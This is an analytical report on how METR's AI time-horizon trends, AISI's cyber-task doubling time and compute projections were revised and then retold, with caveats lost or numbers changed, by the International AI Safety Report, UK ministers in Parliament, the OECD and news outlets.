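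The 80% horizons are even less settled. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that they are roughly ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignore how much difficulty varies. A statistician who works with METR partly agreed, saying that the post's method of averaging over that variation was correct. But in METR's tests in March 2026, other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, and correcting for errors in the human timings might add another 20%. The disagreement matters to governments because the International AI Safety Report of 2026 projects from an 80% horizon.

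*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed success threshold is unfair to models, because people fail at long tasks too. It instead measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, and finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Kwa and colleagues already distrusted the human success rates. By METR's own method, the testers had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues blamed the pay scheme, which encouraged testers to guess quickly or give up and switch to a task where they expected to earn more. If they are right, the 1.9-month figure partly reflects how METR paid its testers.

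The time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found this with tasks of 3 to 30 minutes, though they do not dispute the exponential trend. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, and Kwa still doesn't know why. He also reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. At seven months per doubling, that puts visual computer use three to four years behind.

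### The revisions of January and March 2026

In his note of 22 January 2026, Kwa wrote that he thought the most important numbers were a doubling every six to seven months and a one-month horizon in 2030, and that the paper had done well on both. A week later METR released a new version of the series, with 73 tasks added, 15 removed and 53 changed. This brought the total to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions.

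The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. This made the trend since 2023 steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so that figure still relied on their old estimates.

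The March revision removed a mistaken penalty from METR's fitting procedure. The penalty had made every success curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about six weeks of progress on the trend since 2023. By itself, the correction should have lengthened the doubling time slightly. METR's post gives no new doubling time, but according to Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, METR's results file later showed about 188 days for the whole series and about 129 days since 2023. Those figures include models that METR added after January, so they do not isolate the effect of the correction.

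| Trend fitted from | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks | After the March correction, as Poleg reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | about 188 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | about 129 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | no figure |

The January revision therefore changed the doubling time much more than the March one did, and only for the recent trends. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about seven times as much as one that doubles every 165 days. The projected date also depends on which row a writer picks. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks in late 2025, the 2019 trend reaches one working month in mid-2028, the 2023 trend in autumn 2027 and the 2024 trend in early 2027.

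*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes a forecast based on the 2019 to 2025 pace (the top row), which implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making it, the researcher thought the forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, already had a horizon of 12 hours, even after METR's March correction.

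In the March post, METR also estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about threefold of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within fourfold. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so METR suspects that most of its longest tasks are shorter than it recorded. A rough correction would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues were concerned about the opposite error, that leaving out failed attempts made long tasks look too short. METR has too few human timings of long tasks to tell which error is larger.

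The fitted curve can also give odd results. METR tried marking Claude Opus 4.6 as successful on every task under 15 minutes, which can only raise its success rate. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve dropped more steeply. By May, METR was warning that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### The Key Updates of October and November 2025

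The International AI Safety Report began using the measure before either revision. Its January 2025 edition had projected training compute, but much of that year's progress came from other sources. In October, the First Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) attributed recent gains mainly to better training after a model's initial training run and to more compute for each question, rather than simply to larger models. Projections of training compute miss much of this progress, but task length can reflect it.

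They defined the 50% time horizon, noted that it came from software engineering and reasoning tasks, and reported that the best result had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. They gave no doubling time and did not project the trend forward, so the passage has no "if current trends continue" caveat. A reader could still work out a rate, since going from 18 minutes to two hours in 12 months means doubling every 4.4 months, much faster than the seven months in METR's headline.

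The 50% threshold appears in only some parts of the update. The key information on capabilities gives a 50% success rate on "some coding tasks that would take humans over two hours". The introduction says only that AI can complete some software tasks "that take humans hours". The highlights at the front omit task length and instead warn about the gap between benchmarks and real work. The update supports that warning with results from more realistic tests, in which the best agents completed fewer than 40% of customer service tasks, 30% of the tasks in a simulated software firm and 12% of open-ended web tasks.

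The update gives no measurement error for its figure of "over two hours". METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time was 138 minutes, with an interval from 68 to 281 minutes. Three months later METR revised the estimate to more than three and a half hours. The update also suggests that similar exponential trends may apply in other fields, with the caveat that AI performs worse there and the evidence is weaker. The caveat is accurate, but "worse" understates the gap in visual computer use, which is 40- to 100-fold.

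On the day the update came out, its chair and two lead writers published an article for the public, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). They reported that task length at 50% reliability had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, which implies a doubling every 4.4 months. They kept the 50% threshold, limited the finding to software engineering and related research tasks, and attributed it to one study.

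Their expectations went further than the update's. "If current trends continue, the next year will likely bring another set of advances", they wrote, adding that people would soon take these new capabilities for granted. The condition covers AI progress in general and gives no number, and "will likely" makes the sentence partly a forecast. Elsewhere in the article they argued, without the condition, that because models had improved largely without bigger training runs, AI was "more likely to continue improving than to plateau".

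The same fact can support a more cautious conclusion. If reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, produced a burst of progress, the burst may end when developers can no longer increase their spending on it so quickly. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Both conclusions are reasonable guesses about a method that had been in wide use for only about a year.

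| Caveat | Kwa and colleagues | First Key Update | Article for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | the trend continues and carries over to real work | none, since it makes no projection | "if current trends continue", about AI progress in general |
| Scope | software and research tasks, tidier than real work | software and reasoning tasks; weak results on realistic work | software and related research tasks; weak results on realistic work |
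| Success threshold | 50% and 80% | 50%, missing from the introduction | 50% |
| Measurement error | confidence intervals | none for task length | none |
| Break risks | compute, agent training, automated AI research | none for task length | none, only "a wide range of potential futures" |

In November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management. Its introduction refers to the October findings on "autonomous operation" without giving a task length or a threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute published the next official figures on task length in December, having measured time horizons for cyber tasks.

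## AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report and what ministers said of it, December 2025 to February 2026

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared most of its test results only with the rest of government and with AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, gave the public its first overview of these results. A minister had already told Parliament that the government expected their upward trend to continue.

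### What AISI measured

AISI had tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, and the Trends Report focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025. Some of the tests are cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a piece of code, which AISI grades by how much experience a person would need. In late 2023 the best models succeeded on apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time, and by late 2025 they succeeded about half the time. The executive summary's starting figure of "just over 10%" is for early 2024, so it is compatible with the late 2023 figure. AISI defines an apprentice inconsistently, as someone with one to three years of professional experience in the glossary but less than one year in the list of milestones. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience.

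AISI also used METR's method to work out time horizons for its cyber tasks. The task length at which the best models succeeded half the time rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at "roughly eight months, as an estimated upper bound".

AISI gave an upper bound on the doubling time, so it was claiming that cyber horizons had grown at least 2.8-fold a year. The rounded endpoints don't show growth that fast. Going from exactly ten minutes to exactly an hour in about 28 months would mean doubling every 11 months. Doubling every eight months would mean growing about elevenfold over that period, for instance from six minutes to just under 70.

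AISI doesn't explain why the figure is an upper bound, but the appendix to its report contains a plausible reason. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version and plotted the result at the original release date, which makes older models look better than they were and flattens the trend. AISI also thinks it may underestimate what models can do, because it doesn't always build custom software around them or let them use as much compute as they could. That would make the measured doubling time too long only if it affected newer models more than older ones. AISI staff wrote in a May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that recent models do gain the most from a larger compute budget. By then AISI had also estimated shorter doubling times.

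The eight-month figure has other weaknesses. The task lengths are experts' estimates rather than measured times, so they are open to the same errors as METR's untimed tasks. AISI doesn't name the models it tested, so nobody outside can refit the curve, as critics did with METR's data. The tasks are also narrower than a real attack. AISI separately tested models in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where an attack takes many steps over nine stages. The models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely completed the other two.

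AISI suggested that doubling times are similar in other fields, citing METR's work on mathematics, visual computer use and competitive programming. The similarity is only in the rate of improvement, since METR found far shorter time horizons in visual computer use than in software.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that it "should not be read as a forecast" and that the trajectory remained uncertain. AISI's companion blog post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, stated that the trends were "not guaranteed to continue" but that "we must take seriously the possibility that they will". AISI therefore made no projection, conditional or otherwise. But it described the trend in the present tense, as something that "is doubling", which makes it easy to assume the doubling will continue.

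### How the eight-month figure travelled

The executive summary begins with a much looser version of the finding: "Performance in some areas is doubling every eight months". Many readers will take "performance" to mean the success rate rather than task length, and a success rate of 50% can double only once. "Some areas" is also too broad, because AISI itself measured a doubling time only for cyber tasks. A few lines later, the summary specifies the length of cyber tasks and restores "roughly", but leaves out the 50% threshold and the upper bound.

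Officials also published two shorter texts the same day. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) contains no doubling time or success rates. Its only reference to future progress is a promise to prepare for "the possibility of rapid transformative impacts".

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, is more careful than the opening of AISI's own summary. It says that the duration of "some cyber tasks" AI could complete without human direction was "roughly doubling every eight months". It also says that the report was "not a prediction about the future" and that AISI had run controlled tests, which differ from real-world use. However, it wrongly describes expert-level tasks as requiring "up to 10 years of experience", when AISI gave 10 years as the minimum.

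News coverage depended largely on which of these texts a journalist had used. DIGIT, a technology news site, followed the press release almost word for word, including the mistake about experts. Computer Weekly used the same sentence but dropped "some" and "roughly", and wrote that the duration "appears to be doubling". Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*, a digest of a Guardian story, reported that models were doubling their performance "in some areas", as in the executive summary. Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts* changed this to "some critical areas" and reported that apprentice-level success rose from 10% to 50% "in just one year", although AISI's starting figure was for early 2024. The BBC's *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says* applied the doubling,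 "in some cases", to AI's ability to spot and exploit security flaws.

| Version | What doubles | Scope | Success threshold | Measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends Report, body | task length | AISI's cyber tasks | 50% | "roughly", "estimated upper bound" |
| Executive summary, opening | "performance" | "some areas" | none | none |
| Executive summary, on cyber | task length | cyber tasks | none | "roughly" |
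| Factsheet | no figure | – | – | – |
| Press release | task length | "some cyber tasks", in controlled tests | none | "roughly" |
| DIGIT | task length | "some cyber tasks" | none | "roughly" |
| Computer Weekly | task length | cyber tasks | none | "appears to be" |
| BBC | ability to spot and exploit flaws | "in some cases" | none | none |
| Briefly | performance | "some areas" | none | none |
| Hyperight | performance | "some critical areas" | none | none |

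AISI gave journalists little information on the other three caveats. It named nothing that might break the cyber trend and did not discuss whether experts disagreed about the trend's pace. It stated no condition, but it warned against reading the report as a forecast. The press officers kept that warning, which is missing from the executive summary.

AISI later wrote that its estimate had been eight months at both 50% and 80% reliability, so omitting the success threshold did not distort the growth rate. But a reader of the press release might well take "can complete" to mean that models complete these tasks reliably, when they fail half the time.

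The body of the report gave eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, but the executive summary dropped that qualification and no later account restored it. Someone who took eight months as AISI's best estimate would have planned for slower progress than the evidence suggested. AISI itself left out the qualification in its May 2026 post, which referred to "our November 2025 estimate of 8 months" and described a later, shorter doubling time as an acceleration. Part of that change could be the gap between the upper bound and the true doubling time.

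### "Which we expect to continue" and "almost certain"

Ministers said a good deal to Parliament in these months about the overall direction of AI, and how sure they sounded varied from one week to the next. The eight-month figure did not come up when they answered questions in the Lords on 26 January and 3 February.

| Date | Minister | Words about the future |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Kanishka Narayan | an upward trend "which we expect to continue" |
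| 17 December 2025 | Baroness Lloyd of Effra | "considerable debate and uncertainty" about human-level AI and superintelligence |
| 8 January 2026 | Lord Leong | "We cannot be sure how AI will develop" |
| 26 January 2026 | Baroness Lloyd of Effra | "continued growth almost certain" |
| 29 January 2026 | Baroness Lloyd of Effra | "we cannot be sure how AI will develop" |
| 3 February 2026 | Lord Leong | "Some experts believe" AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 |

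Narayan, the AI minister, was answering a written question about requiring developers to test advanced models before release. He wrote that AISI's findings showed "a clear upward trend in AI system capabilities" over the previous 18 months, "which we expect to continue" (Hansard, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The "we" makes this the government's forecast, not AISI's. It gives no probability, and it is cautious because it gives no rate. But AISI had not yet published its report, so MPs could not see the findings behind the forecast.

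On 26 January, Lord St John of Bletso asked what economic and labour market risks superintelligent AI would bring, as distinct from generative AI. Lloyd, a junior minister in the technology department, acknowledged a lot of debate about the path and pace of AI development. She then told the House that AISI "has reported a sharp rise in AI capabilities over the past 18 months", adding "with continued growth almost certain". Hansard's text, in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), confirms the wording and the speaker. The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* mistakenly puts Lloyd's name above the next question, which Viscount Camrose asked.

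UK intelligence analysts reserve "almost certain" for the top of their probability scale. AISI did not use the term in the Trends Report, in the blog post on the five key findings or in its later post on cyber time horizons, where staff described their fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". In another December post, AISI wrote of "rapid capability growth" and "hard numbers", which are claims about the past. AISI came closest to giving a probability when it called it "plausible" that the trend might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the coming years. Officials may have had an unpublished AISI assessment, since the institute shares much of its work only inside government, but peers would have had no way to check it.

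The 18-month figure suggests another explanation. AISI said its report drew on two years of testing, whereas 18 months is the period Narayan gave in his October answer. Lloyd's sentence looks like a reworking of his, with "we expect" changed to "almost certain" and the expectation now seeming to come from AISI. Strictly, her "with" clause could be her own addition to what AISI had reported, but few people listening in the chamber would have made that distinction.

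Lloyd's claim about AI is easier to defend than its attribution. "Continued growth" would be false only if models stopped improving, whereas AISI's warning that trends might not continue applies to the more demanding claim that models will keep improving at the measured rate. Coming straight after "a sharp rise", though, "continued growth" sounds like a continued sharp rise, and she did not say over what period it was almost certain.

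Three days later, on 29 January, the Lords held a full debate on superintelligent AI, and Lloyd's closing speech was much more cautious. Parallel Parliament records her saying that "we cannot be sure how AI will develop and impact society" over the next five, ten or twenty years. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) shows that Leong, a government whip who also answered for the government on AI, had used almost the same words on 8 January. Each went on to call for "evidence-based foresight to inform action". This was probably the department's standard line. Lloyd had also stressed uncertainty in a written answer on 17 December, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Her "almost certain" was an exception, and she neither repeated nor withdrew it in the debate.

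Peers who cited the Trends Report mostly cited a different passage. On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quoted AISI's warning that, in a worst case, models' unintended behaviour could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The same warning was quoted again in the debate three days later (Parallel Parliament). Both quotations kept "worst-case" and "could" but left out the next lines, in which AISI calls the outcome uncertain.

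### Three dates for superintelligence

On 3 February, in an exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Baroness Berger asked the government when it expected superintelligence that could surpass human capabilities. Leong replied that there was considerable debate and that some experts believed AI "could exceed human capabilities by 2030". Berger thanked him and took his answer to mean that superintelligence "is expected to emerge" within "the next couple of years". She had turned some experts' belief about a date roughly four years away into a general expectation for the next two, and Leong did not correct her.

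His own wording had also changed since January. On 8 January he said that some experts thought AGI could arrive by 2030, but that nobody could be sure. On 3 February he gave the same year in answer to a question about superintelligence and left out the caveat. AISI's glossary defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses humans across most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

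Later in the same session, Lord Ranger of Northwood said that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". Leong answered only his question about small businesses. Peers had now heard three timescales, none attributed to a named expert or survey. Lord Markham then asked whether the government was producing its own forecast and when the House would see it. Leong replied with figures for public spending on AI.

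Lord Tarassenko had asked for an expert group to study what the increasing rate of progress might mean. Leong replied that AISI had conducted "more than 30 such tests" in "the last couple of months". He was probably thinking of the 30 or more models AISI had tested since November 2023, a period of about two years. He had given that figure correctly in January.

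## The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 and its retellings

Bengio's team published the second International AI Safety Report on 3 February 2026, the same day Lord Leong told peers that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030. This was the first edition to project task length to a future date. Section 1.3, "Capabilities by 2030", contains that projection, two figures for the growth of training compute and a discussion of what might disrupt either trend.

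### One trend in five wordings

The International AI Safety Report took the trend from METR's original suite of tasks, on which the 80% horizon had reached about half an hour and was doubling roughly every seven months. The report describes this trend in at least five places, in different words each time.

| Place | Wording | Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1.3, on the drivers of progress | agents "could" complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 | "If this trend continues" | 80% |
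| Section 1.3, on problem-solving | agents "could" complete hours-long software projects by 2027–2028 and days-long ones by the end of the decade | "If it were to continue" | 80%, with a warning that many professions need more |
| Section 1.3, key information | agents "will be able to" complete well-scoped software tasks of multiple days by 2030 | if capabilities improve "at their current rate" | none |
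| Section 1.1 | the "complexity" of software benchmark tasks that agents can complete doubles about every seven months | no projection | none |
| Key developments, at the front | agents can "reliably complete" some half-hour coding tasks | no projection | "reliably" |

"Will" is the natural verb in the key information, because if the trend continues, the rest of the sentence is arithmetic. The "could" in the body adds a second hedge that the logic doesn't need, but that hedge becomes useful once someone cuts the condition. Without the condition, the key information becomes a forecast, while the body's sentence still describes a possibility. Officials in a hurry are more likely to copy the key information, which sits in a box at the start of the section.

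The condition in the box is also vaguer. The condition in the body is that task length doubles every seven months, which anyone can check against METR's next results. The box refers to the rate at which "capabilities" in general improve, for which there is no single measure. If agents got better at software while progress in other fields slowed, readers could disagree about whether the condition still held.

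In the list of key developments, "reliably" means an 80% success rate. In the body, Bengio and colleagues are more careful and suggest that reaching a success rate fit for production may require further innovations. METR's curve gives a rough estimate of the delay. With a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, an agent would reach 98% on tasks of a given length about two and a half years after it reached 80%. The trend reaches 80% on tasks of several days in 2030, so it would not reach 98% on them until 2032. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape at such high success rates, which METR has too few tasks to check.

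Section 1.1 replaces task length with complexity, but a task can be long without being complex, such as transcribing a hundred pages. Nguyen and Fithian's results also suggest that equal increases in length are not equal increases in difficulty for AI. Complexity has no unit, so a reader could not tell whether it had doubled.

Even "several days" is ambiguous. Starting from half an hour in December 2025, the seven-month trend reaches 64 hours in January 2030 and about 190 hours that December, or eight and 24 eight-hour working days. "Several days" fits if "by 2030" means before the year begins, or if a day means 24 hours of work. If the phrase were meant to cover eight-hour days and the whole of 2030, it would have been "several weeks".

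A technical supplement at the end of the section makes the limits of current agents look too sharp. Bengio and colleagues write that models that complete 50% of 2.5-hour tasks complete fewer than 25% of four-hour tasks. But they also write that these models complete 80% of tasks that take 20 to 30 minutes. METR's curve, drawn through the 50% and 80% points, gives a success rate of about 40% at four hours and doesn't fall to 25% until about ten hours. A planner who relied on the supplement would underestimate how often agents complete tasks well beyond 2.5 hours.

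### 125-fold or 3,000-fold

The key information for section 1.3 also cites unnamed "forecasts" that training compute for the largest models could rise 125-fold by 2030 without hitting a hard limit on energy, chips or data. In the body, Bengio and colleagues write that these models could be trained with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today's if growth continued at about 5x a year.

The larger figure comes from five years of growth at 5x a year, which gives 3,125x, so the base year is 2025. The growth rate comes from an Epoch AI page, cited in the report, with "4-5x per year" in its title. Five years at 4x would give only 1,024x. Epoch AI used the lower rate in its own report on 2030, where it projects that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of today's largest.

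The 125-fold figure has no citation and does not appear again in the section. It is exactly 5 × 5 × 5, or three years of growth at 5x a year. The box gives 2030 as the end date, so the three years would have to start in 2027, which makes no sense as a baseline for a report published in February 2026. Three years would fit a projection from 2025 to 2028. Over the full five years from 2025 to 2030, a 125-fold rise means growth of 2.6x a year, about half the 5x rate in the body of the report. That is close to Epoch's estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year, though the report does not connect the two.

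The two figures can't be reconciled by changing the base year, or by reading the 3,000-fold rise as where the trend leads and the 125-fold rise as what the physical limits would allow. At 5x a year, training compute would reach that limit in 2028, but according to the same section, growth at current rates is technically feasible until around 2030. The box may contain an arithmetic error or a number left over from an earlier draft.

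The supplement adds another multiple, measured from GPT-4. The last column below makes the multiples comparable with Epoch's estimate that the largest training run of September 2025 used about 25 times GPT-4's compute.

| Multiple by 2030 | Source | Measured from | Growth per year | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | key information, section 1.3 | not stated | 2.6x, if from 2025 | about 3,100 |
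| 3,000 | body of section 1.3 | today's models | 5x | about 78,000 |
| 10,000 | technical supplement | GPT-4 (2023) | 3.7x | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | Epoch AI | today's largest models | 4x | about 25,000 |

On a common scale, the largest of these figures is 25 times the smallest, and all but Epoch's come from the same section of the same document. The supplement's 10,000 comes from the January 2025 edition, when the team put compute growth at 4x a year. The team raised its estimate of the growth rate to 5x for the new edition but kept the old total.

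Bengio and colleagues also kept the old feasibility analysis, citing Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to support the claim that compute can keep growing at current rates. Epoch tested growth of 4x a year. At 5x a year from 2023, the training run in 2030 would use about 78,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. That is far more than Epoch thought a single site could power, and near the top of its range for several US sites together. Growth of 5x a year until 2030 therefore looks possible only if nearly everything goes well with the power supply.

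The supplement gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts for the power needs of the largest training runs of 2030, up from 1 to 5 gigawatts in the previous edition. Bengio and colleagues expect US construction to support runs of about 10 gigawatts and conclude that energy will probably not stop compute from growing before the end of the decade. Their figures support that conclusion only for the lower half of the range, because a run at the top would need 60% more power than they expect to be available.

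The box also turns the margin of error around a past measurement of algorithmic efficiency into a projected range. The body cites a 2024 study that found efficiency had improved by roughly two to six times a year. Later in the section, the team explains that the study's best estimate was threefold and that the data could not rule out anything from two to six. The box says developers are "projected" to use compute two to six times more efficiently each year, and it omits the body's remark that experts disagree about how long the gains can last.

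The team's example of what this means for regulators contains an error. They write that if progress continued at the upper bound of current estimates, models could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. At the upper bound of sixfold a year, the reduction would be about 1,300-fold after four years and 7,800-fold after five. A reduction of 10 to 100 times over five years corresponds to 1.6 to 2.5 times a year, which is around the lower bound. The difference affects any law that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. If the upper bound is right, by 2030 a developer could train a model as capable as today's largest with a few thousandths of the compute or less, far below a threshold set for today's models.

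### What could break the trends

Most of the reasons Bengio and colleagues give for a slowdown are financial. They describe the returns on investments of hundreds of billions of dollars as uncertain, because consumers on average do not trust AI much and many companies struggle to adopt it. If the revenue doesn't arrive, developers may cut their spending sharply. Training compute would then grow much more slowly than 5x a year, and progress would depend more on better algorithms.

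Commercial returns can also fall while the technical trend holds. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its scores were in line with scaling laws, which predict technical measures, not what customers will pay. A finance ministry could therefore learn little about what the models are worth from a projection of training compute, even if the projection came true.

The supplement plays down the physical limits. Developers already train on nearly all of the roughly 10¹³ tokens of high-quality text on the public internet. But they can turn to images and video, and models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. In fields without checkable answers, such as creative writing or strategy, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next. Chip factories take years to build, but a single AI company can hold 10% to 40% of the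 world's data-centre AI chips, so the leaders can keep scaling for a while when total supply grows slowly. The team concludes that chips are unlikely to stop the growth of the largest models before 2030 "if investment is sustained".

The trend might instead speed up if AI systems took over more AI research. The evidence so far is mixed. On a benchmark of research engineering, agents do better than people on two-hour tasks and worse on eight-hour ones. In the pilot study that gave the 20% and 8% estimates of rapid acceleration, forecasters raised their estimate to 18% for a world in which AI beats human researchers on projects lasting a month. Kwa and colleagues' trend line reaches software tasks of one working month, at 50% success, in about 2029. If research follows software, the continuation of the seven-month trend would itself create the conditions in which forecasters think rapid acceleration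 is more likely. But the acceleration might not happen, since large experiments take a long time to produce results however quickly AI can write the code for them.

Bengio and colleagues discuss these risks under separate headings, several paragraphs after the first task-length projection. Anyone who copies only that projection gets the condition but not the reasons the trend might end. They also miss the warnings about reliability and messy real-world work, which appear with the second projection. The executive summary gives no task lengths or dates, but it describes three possibilities for the years to 2030: progress might slow or level off (for example, because of shortages of data or energy), continue at its present pace, or speed up sharply if AI begins to help with AI research.

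Data and energy are odd examples. The supplement says energy will probably not hold back compute before 2030 and lists several ways around a shortage of text. It calls uncertainty about future investment "a major reason" why AI capabilities in the coming years are uncertain, but the summary leaves investment out of its examples and uses planned spending on data centres as evidence for continued growth. A minister who read only the summary would watch the electricity grid for signs of a slowdown, while the body of the report suggests watching AI companies' revenue.

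The section also contains forecasts with probabilities. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath. The report gives no such probabilities for task length, so readers learn what the trend would produce if it continued but not how likely any expert thinks that is.

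### The OECD's four lines

A box in section 1.3 summarises four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper by six OECD staff that appeared on the same day, gives the full versions. The staff consider all four plausible but assign no probabilities, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

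Each scenario has a description of AI in 2030 and a historical analogue. The analogue for stalled progress is the speed of passenger aircraft, and for accelerating progress it is DNA sequencing. Slowing progress resembles the discovery of antibiotics, which was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s, until researchers had found the easy ones. Steady progress resembles Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades.

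In an annex, Hobbs and colleagues turn each scenario into a rule for extending METR's trend line. If progress stalls, the time horizon doubles once more and stops. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If it continues, the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, and if it accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The table starts with GPT-5's original horizons, 137 minutes at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%, and applies these rules from August 2025 to June 2030.

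| Scenario | Horizon in mid-2030, 50% success | Horizon in mid-2030, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | 52 minutes |
| Slows | 62 hours | 12 hours |
| Continues | about 710 hours | about 135 hours |
| Accelerates | beyond the paper's limit of 730 hours | beyond the paper's limit of 730 hours |

In the 50% column, Hobbs and colleagues give four hours if progress stalls and "2 days" if it slows. The second figure stands for 62 hours, which is two days only if a day has 24 hours. They must have counted that way throughout, because their figure of one day for scientific reasoning in the stalled scenario is twice 741 minutes, or 24.7 hours. Their limit of "roughly one month" is 43,830 minutes, a calendar month including nights and weekends. The OECD's month is therefore more than four times as long as METR's working month of 167 hours.

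The time horizon measures how long skilled people work on a task, and people don't work 24 hours a day. The "2 days" in the slow scenario is nearly eight working days, so a reader who takes the phrase at face value will think agents in that scenario are much weaker than the calculation implies.

The difference also explains an apparent contradiction in section 1.3. The OECD's box says that if progress continues, AI in 2030 will perform many professional tasks that take people a month, while Bengio and colleagues' own text, on the same assumption, says AI will complete tasks of several days. Both come from the same seven-month trend. At 80% success, the trend reaches 135 hours in mid-2030, which is five or six days around the clock and more than three working weeks. At 50%, it reaches about 710 hours, or a month as the OECD counts it. The report doesn't explain why the threshold changes or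 how many hours it counts as a day. In the OECD paper, agents that complete tasks of "hours or days" appear in the scenario where progress slows, so a reader comparing the two descriptions would probably conclude that Bengio's team expected a slowdown.

The annex is also inconsistent about GPT-5's 50% horizon, which it gives as 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table. METR's estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, which someone seems to have read as 217. The four-hour figure for the stalled scenario shows that the projections use the correct value.

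Hobbs and colleagues admit that the 10% acceleration is "relatively arbitrary", and the result depends heavily on it. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, AI would reach the level described in the accelerating scenario in 2027. At 3% it would take until 2034, and with no acceleration until 2037. Any trend that accelerates in this way also reaches an infinite horizon at a finite date. Doubling times of 7 months, 6.3 months, 5.7 months and so on never add up to more than 70 months, so the projected horizon becomes infinite in mid-2031. Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at a month partly because they assume that task length is no longer a useful measure beyond that point.

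They also extrapolated trends outside software. The doubling times they observed range from 2.5 months for PhD-level science questions to 20 months for driving, with 4 months for using a computer and 6 for a simulated robot arm in between. In their slow scenario, agents reach a horizon of over a month on science questions, three hours on computer use and ten hours on driving. The key information for section 1.3 of the report states that projections for other fields are scarce, although the paper behind the OECD box contains six. The researchers warn that these six rest on less data, and the science figure suggests that the warning is justified, because a horizon of over a month means little on a test whose questions all take a person far less time. Bengio's team was probably right to leave the projections out, but the better reason is that they are less reliable, not that they are scarce.

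The paper's first pages state that it "should not be reported as representing the official views of the OECD" or its member countries. Bengio and colleagues attribute the scenarios to the OECD, as do Hobbs and colleagues in their executive summary. On its web page for *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the OECD says the paper contributed "empirical foresight" to the safety report. The measured trend is empirical, but the 30% and 10% adjustments are assumptions. The paper describes its scenarios as "plausible but uncertain futures" and not predictions.

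### What the retellings kept

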